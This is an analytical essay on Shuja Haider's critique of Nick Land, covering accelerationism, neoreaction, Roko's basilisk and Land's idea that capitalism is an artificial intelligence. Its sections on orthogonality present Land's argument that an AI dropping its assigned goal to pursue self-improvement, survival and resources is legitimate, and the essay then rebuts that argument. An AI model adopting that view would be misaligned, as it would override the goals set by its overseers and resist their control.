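# Shuja Haider on Nick Land, accelerationism and capitalism as artificial intelligence

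## Haider's essay and the ideas it assumes

Nick Land is a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as an inhuman intelligence assembling itself through human history. In the 2010s he became the chief theorist of neoreaction (NRx), an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian current that the American programmer Curtis Yarvin had begun on a blog under the name Mencius Moldbug. Neoreaction is also called the Dark Enlightenment, a name Land gave it. The writer and musician Shuja Haider discusses both periods of Land's career in *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel*, an essay that the left-wing journal Viewpoint Magazine published on March 28, 2017. He discusses Land and the neoreactionaries alongside the fear of a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. He concludes that the pressing danger comes from machines that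 already exist and from the people who own and build them.

Haider's essay appeared a little over two months into Donald Trump's presidency. Neoreaction was still largely underground in 2017, according to e-flux's *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, but that winter it reached the newspapers. Protesters in London forced the gallery LD50 to close after it hosted a conference and exhibition featuring Land and other far-right figures. Shortly before that, Politico, citing one unnamed source, had reported that Yarvin was in touch with Trump's strategist Steve Bannon through an intermediary. Yarvin told Vox the same day that the idea was "preposterous," and a few days later told The Atlantic that his go-between was a Twitter account whose owner claimed to be a fascist nudist bodybuilder. Haider reports the Bannon story as unverified. *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, a later look back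 from inside the rationalist scene, suggests that critics of the tech industry took an interest in neoreaction because they wanted a right-wing villain, and were lucky to find Yarvin, since tech employees leaned about ten to one Democratic.

Haider begins with Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, and takes from it the idea of a self-fulfilling prediction. That idea leads him to Land, whose path he traces from a British philosophy department, through the French theory behind accelerationism, to Yarvin's blog. He then describes the neoreactionary program of leaving a society instead of voting in it, running states as companies, and opposing "the Cathedral," Yarvin's name for the universities, the media and the civil service. Haider argues that little of this is new, because respectable American magazines had long printed milder versions of the same scientific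 racism and market doctrine. The last third of the essay covers machine-learning systems that absorb the prejudices in their data, the wealth of Silicon Valley's owners, and left accelerationism, a rival project to use capitalist technology for egalitarian ends. Haider ends by calling on "the rest of us" to shut the capitalist machine down.

Haider says neoreactionaries deserve no credit for ideas the mainstream already held, and that they only took those ideas to their conclusion. When the art journal e-flux circulated an excerpt, its notice, *Neoreactionism*, slightly misstated this claim by crediting him with showing that neoreaction is a central element of the Republican Party.

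### Unfriendly AI and the Basilisk

The Basilisk comes from LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky created in 2009. According to Arc Magazine, Yudkowsky spent his teens wanting to create superintelligence, and his original aim in founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000 was to speed its arrival.

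Yudkowsky came to worry that a machine a little smarter than its makers could improve its own design, that the improved machine could do the same again, and that before long nobody would be able to stop it. The argument assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't make the machine kind. A powerful enough machine pursuing a goal that leaves people out would use up the things they need to live. RationalWiki is critical of Yudkowsky, but its article *Roko's basilisk* gives a fair account of this point, saying that such a machine could destroy humanity as a side effect, without any malice. Yudkowsky's circle calls a superintelligence with such a goal "unfriendly," and the institute's project was to work out how to build a "friendly" one first.

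Haider explains all this through the Terminator films. The killer in the first film stands for unfriendly AI, and the protector in the second stands for friendly AI. The comparison is useful but slightly misleading, because the killer in the film sets out to kill people, whereas the machine in the argument has no feelings about them either way. The difference matters because Haider ends the essay by telling readers to forget about killer robots, and someone who accepts the argument above could do that and still worry about AI.

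Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, describes Yudkowsky as a public prophet of disaster with a mainstream book out. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) presents his colleague Nate Soares as someone who kept pressing the case after most people had moved on.

On July 23, 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might want to have been built sooner, and so might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped. It would punish the dead by torturing simulations of them. The threat could only influence people who had heard of it, so reading about it was supposed to be dangerous. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

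Yudkowsky answered the next day, in capitals, that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things." He then banned the subject from the forum for five years, according to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*. The idea has an obvious flaw, because once the machine exists, torturing people can't make it exist any earlier. Some people on the forum took the post seriously because they favored theories of rational choice on which an agent might carry out such a threat anyway. Haider writes that the post caused panic and nightmares. A few people may have lost sleep, but the Wikipedia article notes that later writers dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated. The critic Elizabeth Sandifer, who is unsympathetic to the forum, wrote in a May 2016 blog post, *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that the Basilisk didn't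 frighten many people and that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in it.

None of this weakens Haider's argument much, because he doesn't need the Basilisk to be credible. He is interested in its structure, in which people act on a published prediction and so make it come true. Haider connects this with "hyperstition," a word from Land's circle for a fiction that helps to make itself real.

Haider and Sandifer both make clear that Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction, and Haider quotes him as saying, "I am actively hostile to neoreaction." Yudkowsky's circle and the neoreactionaries are connected mostly by acquaintance. Michael Anissimov, once MIRI's media director, left in 2013 and started a neoreactionary forum called More Right. Yarvin used to comment on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky got his start, and the investor Peter Thiel put money into both men's ventures. People who were active on LessWrong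 told Sandifer that a significant part of the community had once been openly neoreactionary.

That overlap is real, but Haider also repeats, without comment, a claim from Breitbart that neoreactionaries "appeared quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com." The movement can't have started there, because Yarvin published his first manifesto in April 2007, about two years before LessWrong opened. Neoreaction later gained readers and some recruits from the forum.

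Sandifer had grouped Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land together before Haider did. In April 2016 she posted an excerpt from *Neoreaction a Basilisk* that introduces them as her three main characters. By July, owlectomy was reading the e-book as a crowdfunding backer, according to a review also titled *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (owlectomy, 2016). The expanded edition was on sale by December 2017, judging from a Goodreads review. Sandifer has explained that she included Yudkowsky because she needed somebody who wasn't evil. Her book, which owlectomy calls "philosophy-as-horror," takes apart the three men's arguments, with digressions on Frantz Fanon and William Blake. Haider is less interested in their arguments as philosophy and uses the same men as evidence about an industry, its money and its machines.

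### Nick Land

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he was giving a course called "Current French Philosophy" in 1992. He published one book in those years, *The Thirst for Annihilation*, a study of the French writer Georges Bataille, but his reputation rests on his essays, which came out in 2011 as *Fanged Noumena*. Wark's *On Nick Land* (2017) describes how Land attacked Immanuel Kant and capitalism together in the early essays. On Land's reading, the mind as Kant describes it admits nothing from outside except in forms it has fixed beforehand, and capital treats the colonies the same way, taking the products of cheap labor while keeping the laborers behind a border. In the 1980s Land still wrote hopefully of "a radical international socialism," but by the 1990s he expected capital itself to demolish the order he had attacked.

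Land had reached that position by 1993, the year of "Machinic Desire," the essay in which he describes capitalism as an artificial intelligence. Haider presents the essay as a product of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru), which Sadie Plant, a self-described cyberfeminist, founded only after she joined Warwick in 1995. Its members wrote about science fiction, cryptography, jungle music, H. P. Lovecraft and French philosophy in a hybrid form they called theory-fiction. Plant left in 1997 and Land took over. The Ccru was never a department, though Haider first introduces it as one. In 1997 Warwick's director of graduate studies told the journalist Simon Reynolds that it had never officially existed, because Plant hadn't filed the paperwork.

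Land resigned in 1998 according to Haider, or in 1997 according to Sandifer. He reappeared in Shanghai as a journalist, writing newspaper columns and travel guides, including one to the city's 2010 Expo. In 2012 he published "The Dark Enlightenment," a series of essays that organized the ideas in Yarvin's enormous blog into something like a system. By October 2016 he had a column at the Daily Caller, an American right-wing news site.

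Haider presents Land as a prophet who became someone else's follower. Wark declines to read Land's later politics into his early work, and the socialist passages are a good reason for caution. Even so, Haider gave Land this much attention before most journalists did. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right*, one of the earlier surveys he lists, had complained that the attention paid to Yarvin was obscuring Land. But in 2025 Spike Art Magazine found Land "suddenly everywhere", from the Financial Times to Tucker Carlson, and d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, attributes his growing influence to the public debate about artificial intelligence.

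### "Accelerate the process"

Accelerationism is a family of views holding that people should speed up the technological and economic forces capitalism has released instead of resisting them. Haider traces it to two French books of the 1970s. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari argued that earlier societies tied production and desire to particular places, customs and taboos, and that capitalism loosens these ties. A peasant whose family has worked one valley for centuries, for example, becomes a wage laborer who can work anywhere, making anything. Deleuze and Guattari called this process deterritorialization. They thought it was never complete, because capitalism keeps pulling what it has loosened back into older forms, above all the family. *Escape Velocities* (Williams, 2013) gives the later example of Thatcher and Reagan, who deregulated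 markets while preaching pseudo-Victorian family values.

The economist Samir Amin was advising Third World countries to respond to such a system by withdrawing from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari proposed that revolutionaries instead go further in the market's own direction, to "accelerate the process." In *Malign Velocities*, the critic Benjamin Noys (2014) explains that they hoped to bring about capitalism's meltdown, not to strengthen it.

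Haider reports this as a thesis, but the passage, which Noys quotes at length, is mostly questions ("Or might it be to go in the opposite direction?"), and Deleuze and Guattari credit its famous phrase to Nietzsche. Noys takes the questions as rhetorical and finds the recommendation "explicit enough," so Haider isn't misreading Deleuze and Guattari, though he leaves out how tentative they were. Noys grants that this is one extreme moment in a book that also suggests other directions, and Williams says that they ultimately advised caution, for fear of total destruction.

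Jean-François Lyotard replied to Deleuze and Guattari in *Libidinal Economy* (1974). They had treated desire as a force outside capitalism, which capitalism feeds on and revolutionaries might turn against it. Lyotard said that no desire exists outside capitalism, and he was willing to conclude that the English poor who went into the mines and foundries enjoyed the ruin of their bodies and the breakup of their villages. Haider says that Lyotard took the idea "in the opposite direction." Noys describes Lyotard as complaining that Deleuze and Guattari hadn't gone far enough, which seems more accurate, although the two books do disagree about emancipation and perhaps that's all Haider means. Haider also says that Lyotard "proudly" called *Libidinal Economy* his "evil book," but in Noys's telling Lyotard used the phrase years later, after he had lost most of his friends on the left over his remark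 about the workers, which doesn't sound much like pride.

The word "accelerationism" came decades after the books. Haider says that Noys first called the tendency "Deleuzian Thatcherism," when Land was writing at Warwick, and renamed it "accelerationism" in a 2010 book. Noys's own account confirms the first half of this. He recalls coming across Land's work in the early 1990s, while writing a thesis on Bataille, and coining the earlier phrase then, after reading Land alongside discussions of the New Right and its plans to "dissolve" the state.

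Haider's date for the term, 2010, is two years late. Noys (2008) used it in *Accelerationism*, a blog post of October 20, where he wrote "This is a term I've coined" and added that somebody might have got there first. The word had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), which Noys later remembered having read. His book *The Persistence of the Negative*, which brought the term to a wider academic readership, came out in 2010. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, gives the same date as Haider.

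The word's original reference matters more than the two-year gap between Noys's post and his book. Noys never mentions Land in the 2008 post. He calls *Libidinal Economy* "the book of accelerationism" and takes his other examples from Bertolt Brecht, Roland Barthes and a recent study of computer networks. The definition in his 2010 book, which Williams quotes, refers to the French writers of the 1970s. They reason that if capitalism generates the forces that will dissolve it, radicals ought to make capitalism more extreme: "the worse the better." Noys objected to this from the start, and preferred Walter Benjamin's picture of revolution as the human race reaching for the emergency brake.

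Accelerationism began as the name for a supposed way out of capitalism. That description roughly fits Land and the Ccru in the 1990s, who by Noys's account still claimed that deterritorialization would set off something capital could no longer control. It fits the later Land badly because, as *A Marxist heresy?* observes, he gave up on any future without capitalism. Haider uses the word for both, and Land has encouraged this by claiming, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, that the whole doctrine was already in *Anti-Oedipus*, forty years before Noys named it. Williams, who helped write the left-accelerationist manifesto and so has a stake in who inherits these ideas, thinks Land "hijacked" Deleuze and Guattari's scheme. In his view, they had asked whether to go further in the movement of the market, and Land said yes without their caution and made capitalism the ultimate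 agent of history.

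## Land's claim that capitalism is an artificial intelligence

Haider's essay in Viewpoint Magazine presents Land's view of capitalism through one sentence from "Machinic Desire." Land writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ..." which has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, the human race. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* notes the resemblance to the Terminator films, a constant reference in Land's early work. In the films, a future machine sends agents into the past to make sure that it comes to exist.

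Much of "Machinic Desire" is about Freud, who thought that a living thing tries to keep its level of stimulation low, as when an animal scratches an itch to relieve it. Land was more interested in addiction, where satisfying the desire strengthens it, and he thought the pursuit of money worked the same way. In *Fanged Noumena*, he asks what could be more impersonal than a wealthy investor trying to double ten billion dollars. He thinks "greed" is the wrong word for this because it describes a personal trait, while this desire has little to do with the investor, who is closer to a machine part. The sentence about the invasion comes a page later, where Land explains why desire of this kind "can seem a little inhuman."

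d'Ancona quotes the short version of Land's claim, "capitalism is AI." Land uses "artificial intelligence" to mean markets, money and machinery taken together, not a computer program. He thinks they are heading for a condition in which they no longer depend on people. He writes that AI won't just appear in a software laboratory, because it already lies in the future and people are on their way to it.

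### What the sentence claims

Land combines several claims, some much easier to believe than others. The easiest is that markets process information and adapt without a planner. When a copper mine floods, for example, the price of copper rises, plumbers switch to plastic pipe, and scrap dealers start collecting old wire. The plumbers and dealers don't need to know about the flood. Most economists would accept this description, but many would hesitate to call the market intelligent, since prices respond to what people will pay and don't form beliefs or choose goals.

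Land calls capitalism intelligent. Markets, he writes, are the "immanent intelligence" of the productive system, meaning that the thinking happens in the trading itself and not in a mind above it. He concludes that taking the market out of an economy would be like curing a worker's false beliefs by removing his cortex. This comparison assumes that only the market does any thinking, but every large company plans internally.

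The claim about reinvestment is hard to find stated plainly in Land's early prose. The clearest version comes from Vincent Lê, a Melbourne philosopher who, according to The Paris End, wrote the first book-length appraisal of Land's ideas. He interviewed Land in July 2024 or later, since they discuss the American Communist Party, which formed that month. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê says that competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production instead of their own consumption. The better means bring in more profit, which producers reinvest in the same way, until improving the means has become the goal. Land told him he agreed with "a huge amount" of this.

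Two hypothetical bolt makers, Ada and Ben, each sell 100,000 boxes a year at $10. Each box costs $9 to make, so each earns $100,000. Ben spends his profit on his house. Ada buys a machine that brings her cost down to $8, earns $200,000 the next year, and spends it on another machine that brings her cost down to $7. She can now cut her price to $8.50 and still make $150,000 on the same sales. Ben has to match her price, so he loses 50 cents on every box, or $50,000 a year. He borrows $300,000 and buys the same machines. With their costs equal again, they undercut each other until the price reaches $7.50, and each now makes $50,000, half what they made at the start.

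Both factories are much better than they were, but neither owner got what they wanted. They can't stop buying machines, because somebody else might buy the next one. An economist would recognize nearly all of this, and so would Marx, who described capital as money that people advance to get more money. But the economist would add that customers now pay $2.50 less per box, which saves them $500,000 a year. So the machines do serve a human purpose, even if it isn't Ada's or Ben's, and the process would stop if people stopped wanting bolts.

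This is a problem for Land's claim that the process has no human goal. His answer in 1993 is that customers' wants aren't independent of the process, because capital spreads like an addiction and reprograms what people desire. Advertisers do change some of what people want, but they would have to change nearly all of it to make human purposes irrelevant, and Land gives no evidence that they do. In the conversation with Lê, he also complains that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs and then spend the eggs on other projects. If that's true, a large share of the output still goes to human purposes.

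Land uses the idea of positive feedback to explain how a process without a goal could produce anything except a mess. Engineers distinguish negative feedback, as in a thermostat that corrects every change in temperature, from positive feedback, as in a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and howls. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was mostly interested in stability, and his successors tended to regard positive feedback as a fault that would wreck the system. In his 1992 essay "Circuitries," Land objects that they had confused runaway processes that burn out, like the howling microphone, with those that last because they redesign themselves as they grow. He counts capitalism among those that last.

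Land's best illustration in "Machinic Desire" comes from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to copy themselves on Earth were clay crystals, and that organic molecules formed within them, took over the copying and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that machines are now taking over from organic life in a similar way. Whether or not Cairns-Smith was right about clay, his proposal shows how one system could assemble itself from another's resources and replace it without anyone planning the change.

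It also does this without any influence from the future, so Land's claim about time is puzzling. He says that the outcome of the process acts backwards on its causes. On a mild reading, next year's profit affects Ada now because she buys her machine in expectation of it. But she is responding to an expectation, which exists in the present and may turn out to be wrong. Economists routinely study expectations without needing a new theory of time.

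Land goes further, telling Lê that capitalism "has already taken the future and is flowing back to us," and that on a radical version of this view we are simulations running inside that future. He compares the puzzle this raises to the Calvinist problem of how people can choose anything if God has already decided everything, which he admits the Calvinists never solved. He doesn't explain how to distinguish a world pulled along by the future from one where people act on their expectations of it. Without a way to do so, this part of the theory is speculative metaphysics, and the economics doesn't depend on it.

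Elsewhere in the same conversation, Land gives an account of how capitalism began that historians could dispute as they would any other. He says the city-states of northern Italy couldn't agree among themselves, so technicians and military engineers could go from one to the next selling whatever gave a city an advantage over its rivals. A city that refused risked having a neighbor use the invention against it, so the cities faced the same competitive pressure as Ada and Ben.

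### Capital and the Basilisk

Right after quoting the sentence, Haider writes, "For Land, the Basilisk was already here." Land had published "Machinic Desire" seventeen years before Roko's post, so Haider is crediting him with anticipating the idea. The two stories are alike in that a machine that doesn't fully exist yet gets people to build it, and those who refuse suffer for it, as Ben does when he spends his profit on his house.

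Land has also written about the Basilisk. jessicata's *Book review* (2024) quotes a blog post in which he said of it that "retrochronic AI infiltration is already driving people out of their minds." In 2015 he devoted a session to it in "Anthropol," a lecture course for the New Centre. According to an unsigned summary of the course, bbnotes' *Anthropol*, he called the Basilisk the most glorious monster in the Western tradition and compared its pressure on people to the discipline of capitalism. A student reportedly remarked that the economy was already paying IT workers less as punishment for not contributing to AI. That is close to the gloss Haider wrote two years later, although the summary is secondhand and the remark isn't Land's.

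Still, capital works very differently from the Basilisk, which is a single agent with a plan and can't threaten anyone who has never heard of it. Ben loses money whether or not he has read Land, and nobody has to decide to punish him, so it can happen even if Ada likes him.

This difference makes capital the more believable of the two. Roko's threat works only if the machine has committed itself to a pointless act. According to bbnotes, Land compared this to nuclear deterrence, where a country has to convince its enemies that it would retaliate even when retaliation had become useless. A market needs no such commitment, because the penalty is what happens when a competitor charges less. Haider's line works well as a comparison of effects, but taken literally it would suggest that Land believed in a vengeful mind, which his account of capital doesn't require.

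### Hyperstition

Haider connects the Basilisk to Land through the idea of hyperstition. Avanessian and Hennig quote Land's definition of it, "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component." Land explains that a superstition is merely a false belief, while a hyperstition brings about its own truth by existing as an idea. He says capitalist economies are especially sensitive to hyperstition because they depend so much on confidence. For example, if a rumor spreads that a bank is about to fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails.

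Land's definition of hyperstition uses an existing term, "self-fulfilling prophecy," and adds the idea of an experimental science in which someone might launch such prophecies on purpose. Compact also attributes to him the stranger idea that these fictions can come true because they are signals from the future. Haider insists that the Basilisk "isn't just a self-fulfilling prophecy" because the prediction generates its own result, but that is more or less what a self-fulfilling prophecy is.

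It isn't clear that the Basilisk is even a hyperstition. It would count as one if somebody built the machine because of Roko's post, but so far the post has produced a ban, some alarm and a great deal of commentary. The "Anthropol" lectures contain a better example. According to bbnotes, Land said in them that Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines could imitate people had started the research it described. Haider's pairing of the Basilisk with hyperstition has still caught on. Zoda's (2021) thesis has a chapter on the Basilisk as "Neoreactionary Hyperstition" and uses one of Haider's phrases about hyperstition as a section title.

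Later in the essay, Haider also calls machine learning "a case of Land's hyperstition", because programs pick up the values of their makers and the prejudices in their data. One of his examples is a program for predicting which defendants would reoffend, which was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. This seems different from hyperstition, because a program that learns a prejudice from old records copies what people already believed without making it true.

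The word would fit if the prediction changed the person. Suppose the program wrongly marks a man as dangerous, a judge keeps him in jail because of the score, and he loses his job and then his apartment. He may come out more likely to commit a crime than when he went in, and if he does, the next version of the program will learn from his case. This loop includes culture, as Land's definition requires. Haider describes only the copying, so he uses one word for two processes, although his example could have supported the stronger claim.

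### Land against the orthogonality thesis

Haider doesn't discuss Land's quarrel with AI-risk theorists, which Land carried on for years on his blog. Their case rests on the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent. In "Against Orthogonality," a post from 2013, Land rejects it. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central passage, which starts from the work of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro had pointed out that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. A machine that makes paperclips has to stay switched on, use its materials efficiently and get hold of more of them, and so does a machine that calculates digits of pi. Land's argument runs roughly as follows:

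1. Almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent the same sub-goals, including survival, efficiency, resources and creativity.
2. In nature, every final goal began as a sub-goal that outgrew its original use.
3. Nothing outside nature supplies purposes.
4. So these sub-goals are the only real purposes there are.

If this is right, a machine that drops its assigned task to make itself more intelligent is doing what all intelligence does, not malfunctioning, and people who call it unfriendly are objecting that it isn't centered on them. Land describes capitalism in the same way, as a process in which the means take over from the ends.

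Defenders of orthogonality accept the first premise. It's a large part of why they're worried, because a machine that seeks resources will compete with people for them. But they deny that shared sub-goals determine the final goal. The paperclip machine and the pi machine behave alike only while they are collecting what they need. Once each has a planet's worth of metal and electricity, one will fill its planet with paperclips and the other will fill its planet with computers.

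The premise about nature also has a problem. People presumably enjoy food because eating kept their ancestors alive, and some now cook elaborate dinners for friends who aren't hungry. Here a sub-goal really has outgrown its use, but the result is a new final goal, cooking for its own sake, which isn't on Omohundro's list. If nature keeps producing such goals, then real purposes go well beyond survival and resources, and Land's premise counts against his conclusion.

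Pollack finds the premise about nature plausible, but he calls the next one, that nothing outside nature supplies purposes, a statement of faith, and he leaves room for God. For readers who don't, he replies that if the universe contains no higher purpose, he may choose whatever goals he likes, such as the health and happiness of human societies. Land calls purely human priorities "monkey business," and Pollack ends by siding with the monkeys. I can't see how Land could answer this without showing that intelligence deserves a loyalty that happiness doesn't.

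In a later post, "Will-to-Think," Land revises a thought experiment from the AI-risk theorists. They often said that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and that a machine would protect its goals in the same way. Land instead imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land says that refusing it means trusting something more than intelligence, and he thinks nobody can defend that position, since defending it takes thought. But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or spend a few years working out which of his values he'd mind losing.

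Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, takes a middle position in her 2024 review. She thinks "Will-to-Think" is probably Land's best essay on the subject and that it defeats the loose idea that intelligence should simply serve the values people have now, because those values are too vague to apply to the real universe until people think them through, and thinking changes them. She doesn't believe this rules out an artificial mind with a fixed goal, such as the paperclip machine, though she suspects one would be very hard to build. She also notices that Land and Yudkowsky use the same evidence. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans invented contraception (her review puts it more abstractly). Land takes evolution's failure as a sign that intelligent beings outgrow the goals set for them, while Yudkowsky takes it as a warning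 about how hard it is to set a goal at all.

The "Anthropol" lectures contain another argument, that the AI-risk theorists contradict themselves. As bbnotes summarizes it, they expect a machine to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, but such a machine would have to care about self-improvement above everything else, so it couldn't have making paperclips as its ultimate goal. This doesn't follow, because a machine could improve itself in order to make more paperclips, just as Ada could buy machines for years while still hoping to retire.

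Land had a stronger argument when he asked whether a superintelligence would be a single mind. A machine that rewrites itself will sometimes make a mistake, so it would be wise to experiment on a copy. If the experiment works, there are two machines, one of them obsolete, and they may disagree about what should happen next. If this happens often enough, the result looks more like a market than a single mind like the Basilisk.

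### AI safety as anti-capitalism

According to bbnotes, Land opened the "Anthropol" course by asking whether people who talk about the risk of AI are talking about capitalism without knowing it. He called this a crude Marxist question, but he made it one of the three levels on which he wanted to study the subject. In his essay, Haider suspects something similar from the left.

In an interview with Land, Lê says that if capitalism is an artificial intelligence, then politics is an AI safety project. Lê classifies social democrats and fascists as trying to make the machine obey, and communists as trying to switch it off. Land accepts most of this classification and replies that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing."

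The analogy between capitalism and AI is strongest where controlling either one needs everyone to cooperate. If a country taxes capital heavily, the capital may move abroad, and if it slows its AI companies for safety, a rival may overtake them. In the lectures Land gave the example of American safety rules that Chinese developers ignored. He doubted that governments could solve either problem, which suits him because he wants the process to escape.

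"Exactly the same thing" is too strong, however. A planned economy could build a superintelligence with the wrong goal, and its engineers wouldn't know how to give it the right one just because private ownership had been abolished. A government could also raise wages or nationalize the railways without making anyone safer from AI. The two causes share an opponent only if one already accepts that capitalism is an AI, so the analogy can't be used as evidence for that claim.

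Lê then asks whether Yarvin's plan to run states as companies might be another attempt to control the machine. Land says no. In his view, a state that was itself property and could defend itself without anyone's permission would end the political interference that holds capital back. He describes the plan as a formalization of "the true accelerational trend."

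## From accelerationism to the Dark Enlightenment

In 1995 Land told the Guardian that "a really big upheaval is coming in 1996," when computers, broadcasting and telecommunications would merge. Compact quotes the prediction and describes the disappointments that followed, first the bursting of the dotcom bubble and then the arrival of social networks. Facebook asked people to use their own names, whereas Land and his colleagues had hoped they would dissolve into anonymous swarms online.

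According to Compact, Land "never stopped being an accelerationist" and only changed his mind about what was holding capital back. He still believed that capital was trying to escape human control, so he had to explain why it hadn't. In the 1990s he had blamed the "Human Security System," his name for the ways society resists being dissolved into technology. By 2013 he blamed the Cathedral almost exclusively.

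### The flat tire

Land gave his explanation in a 2013 blog post, "Re-Accelerationism," which Neon Vagabond's *Re-accelerationism* reprints in full. Haider quotes the paragraph that begins, "Neoreaction is Accelerationism with a flat tire." In it, Land describes industrial capitalism as a machine that keeps speeding up, and says that a second machine has grown beside it, slowing it down while feeding on its growth. A richer country, for example, collects more tax, so it can hire more regulators and pay more benefits. Land finds it comic that people call the growth of this second machine progress.

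The brake is a case of negative feedback, like the thermostat, and Land expects it to work badly. When an old shower runs cold, you turn the tap and nothing happens, so you turn it further and scald yourself. Engineers call this "hunting." Land thinks politics hunts in the same way, swinging between intervention and market reform without ever releasing capital from control. He calls the hope of escaping at the bottom of a crash a delusion, because "the cage can only be broken on the way up." A year earlier, in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), he had said nearly the opposite, that crisis and disintegration offered the West its best chance of a revival.

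In Viewpoint Magazine, Haider introduces the flat-tire paragraph as part of "a blog post criticizing left accelerationism." But Land was answering the science-fiction novelist Charlie Stross, who had joked that neoreactionaries and accelerationists alike were "Trotskyite singularitarians for Monarchism." Land does mock the left accelerationists, as a faction of the brake that would like to go faster, but only in passing, and he puts off any detailed discussion of them as "a joke for another occasion."

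Haider leaves out Land's statement, at the end of the post, that the goal is for capital to escape into runaway growth, which Land calls "strictly equivalent to intelligence explosion." "Intelligence explosion" is AI theorists' term for the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky came to fear. So for Land, freeing capital and creating a superintelligence are the same event. This line connects artificial intelligence and neoreaction, Haider's two subjects, more directly than anything he quotes.

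Haider also omits Land's last thought, that monarchs might have some part in this but "it's by no means obvious that they do." Haider says neoreactionaries don't deny sounding medieval. That is fair to Yarvin, who has called himself a royalist, but less fair to Land, who wants the runaway process and is indifferent to monarchy.

The post's weak point is Land's definition of the Cathedral. He tells readers to imagine whatever it would take to stop capital's acceleration, and says this is what the Cathedral will be. The Cathedral then slows capital by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Haider quotes Anissimov, the former MIRI media director, who defines it more conventionally as the progressive consensus in universities, the media and the civil service. People can check whether those institutions slow capital down, and the record is mixed. University researchers worked on neural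 networks for decades before companies made much money from them. Land told Compact that today's AI is a moment of "triumphant liberal technology," although much of it came from an industry whose progressive culture he had blamed for the slowdown.

The Neon Vagabond blogger, who prefers the early Land, objects that Land saw only one side of politics as a brake on capitalism. Expelling immigrants and trying to bring back factory jobs are also attempts to return society to a familiar state. This objection seems right, and it follows from Land's own theory, since a government that closes its borders to workers and goods interferes with the market.

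### Democracy as plunder

"Re-Accelerationism" doesn't explain what the brake has to do with voting. Land had already argued for that connection in *The Dark Enlightenment*, where he quotes others at such length that it's easy to lose track of who is speaking.

Land starts from an argument by the libertarian theorist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who says that a king exploits his country carefully because he owns it, while an elected politician has the use of it for only a few years and so has less reason to preserve it. Land himself goes further. He argues that a government's opponents will inherit whatever it leaves in the treasury and use it against that government, so politicians have reason to steal what they can and destroy the rest. Voters go along with this because they get a share. Land thinks civilization consists of caring about the future, so he calls democracy very nearly its "precise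 negation."

The argument ignores that parties hope to win again after they lose, that voters have houses, children and pensions to think about, and that kings who owned their countries outright still ruined them in wars. Land includes a table that puts typical annual growth at 5 to 10 percent under "authoritarian capitalism" and 0 to 3 percent under social democracy, but he cites no source. The comparison is also unfair, because poor countries can grow quickly by copying methods that rich ones have already developed. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and kept getting richer.

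If voting makes things worse, people who dislike their government can only leave. Land describes this in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, as a choice between "voice" and "exit," and credits the libertarians Peter Thiel and Patri Friedman with making that choice openly in 2009. One of his examples, which Haider also mentions, is white flight, the movement of prosperous white families from American cities to the suburbs, which Land calls "all exit and no voice." Land passes over the effect on the people who stayed, who lost the tax revenue from the families who could afford to leave.

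Haider says that Land "envisions" a gov-corp, a country run like a company. The word appears in Land's text, but the plan is Yarvin's, and Land is expounding it. It works roughly like this:

1. Somebody draws up a list of everyone whose political influence is worth paying for, including officials, judges, journalists and professors.
2. These people receive shares in the state, in proportion to what their influence is worth.
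3. The shareholders elect a board, which appoints a chief executive to maximize the value of the shares.
4. Residents become customers, who have no vote but can move away if they don't like the service.

Land sums this up as "No voice, free exit." Haider can fairly treat this as Land's own position, since Land later defended the plan to Lê. But in the same sequence, Land says that to recover, the West would need a constitutional republic or something more extreme, a much smaller government, money backed by precious metals, and no central banks. He expects none of this to happen without a catastrophe.

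The plan also conflicts with its own premise. Yarvin gave up on ordinary libertarianism because he decided that nobody can restrain a sovereign power, and that a constitution binds rulers only as far as they allow. In that case, nobody can make the gov-corp let its customers leave. Even if it did let them go, moving is expensive. A family that would lose $40,000 by selling its house and finding new jobs will tolerate any overcharge smaller than that. Haider asks where people are supposed to go, and finds neoreactionary answers that include rival gov-corps and floating cities.

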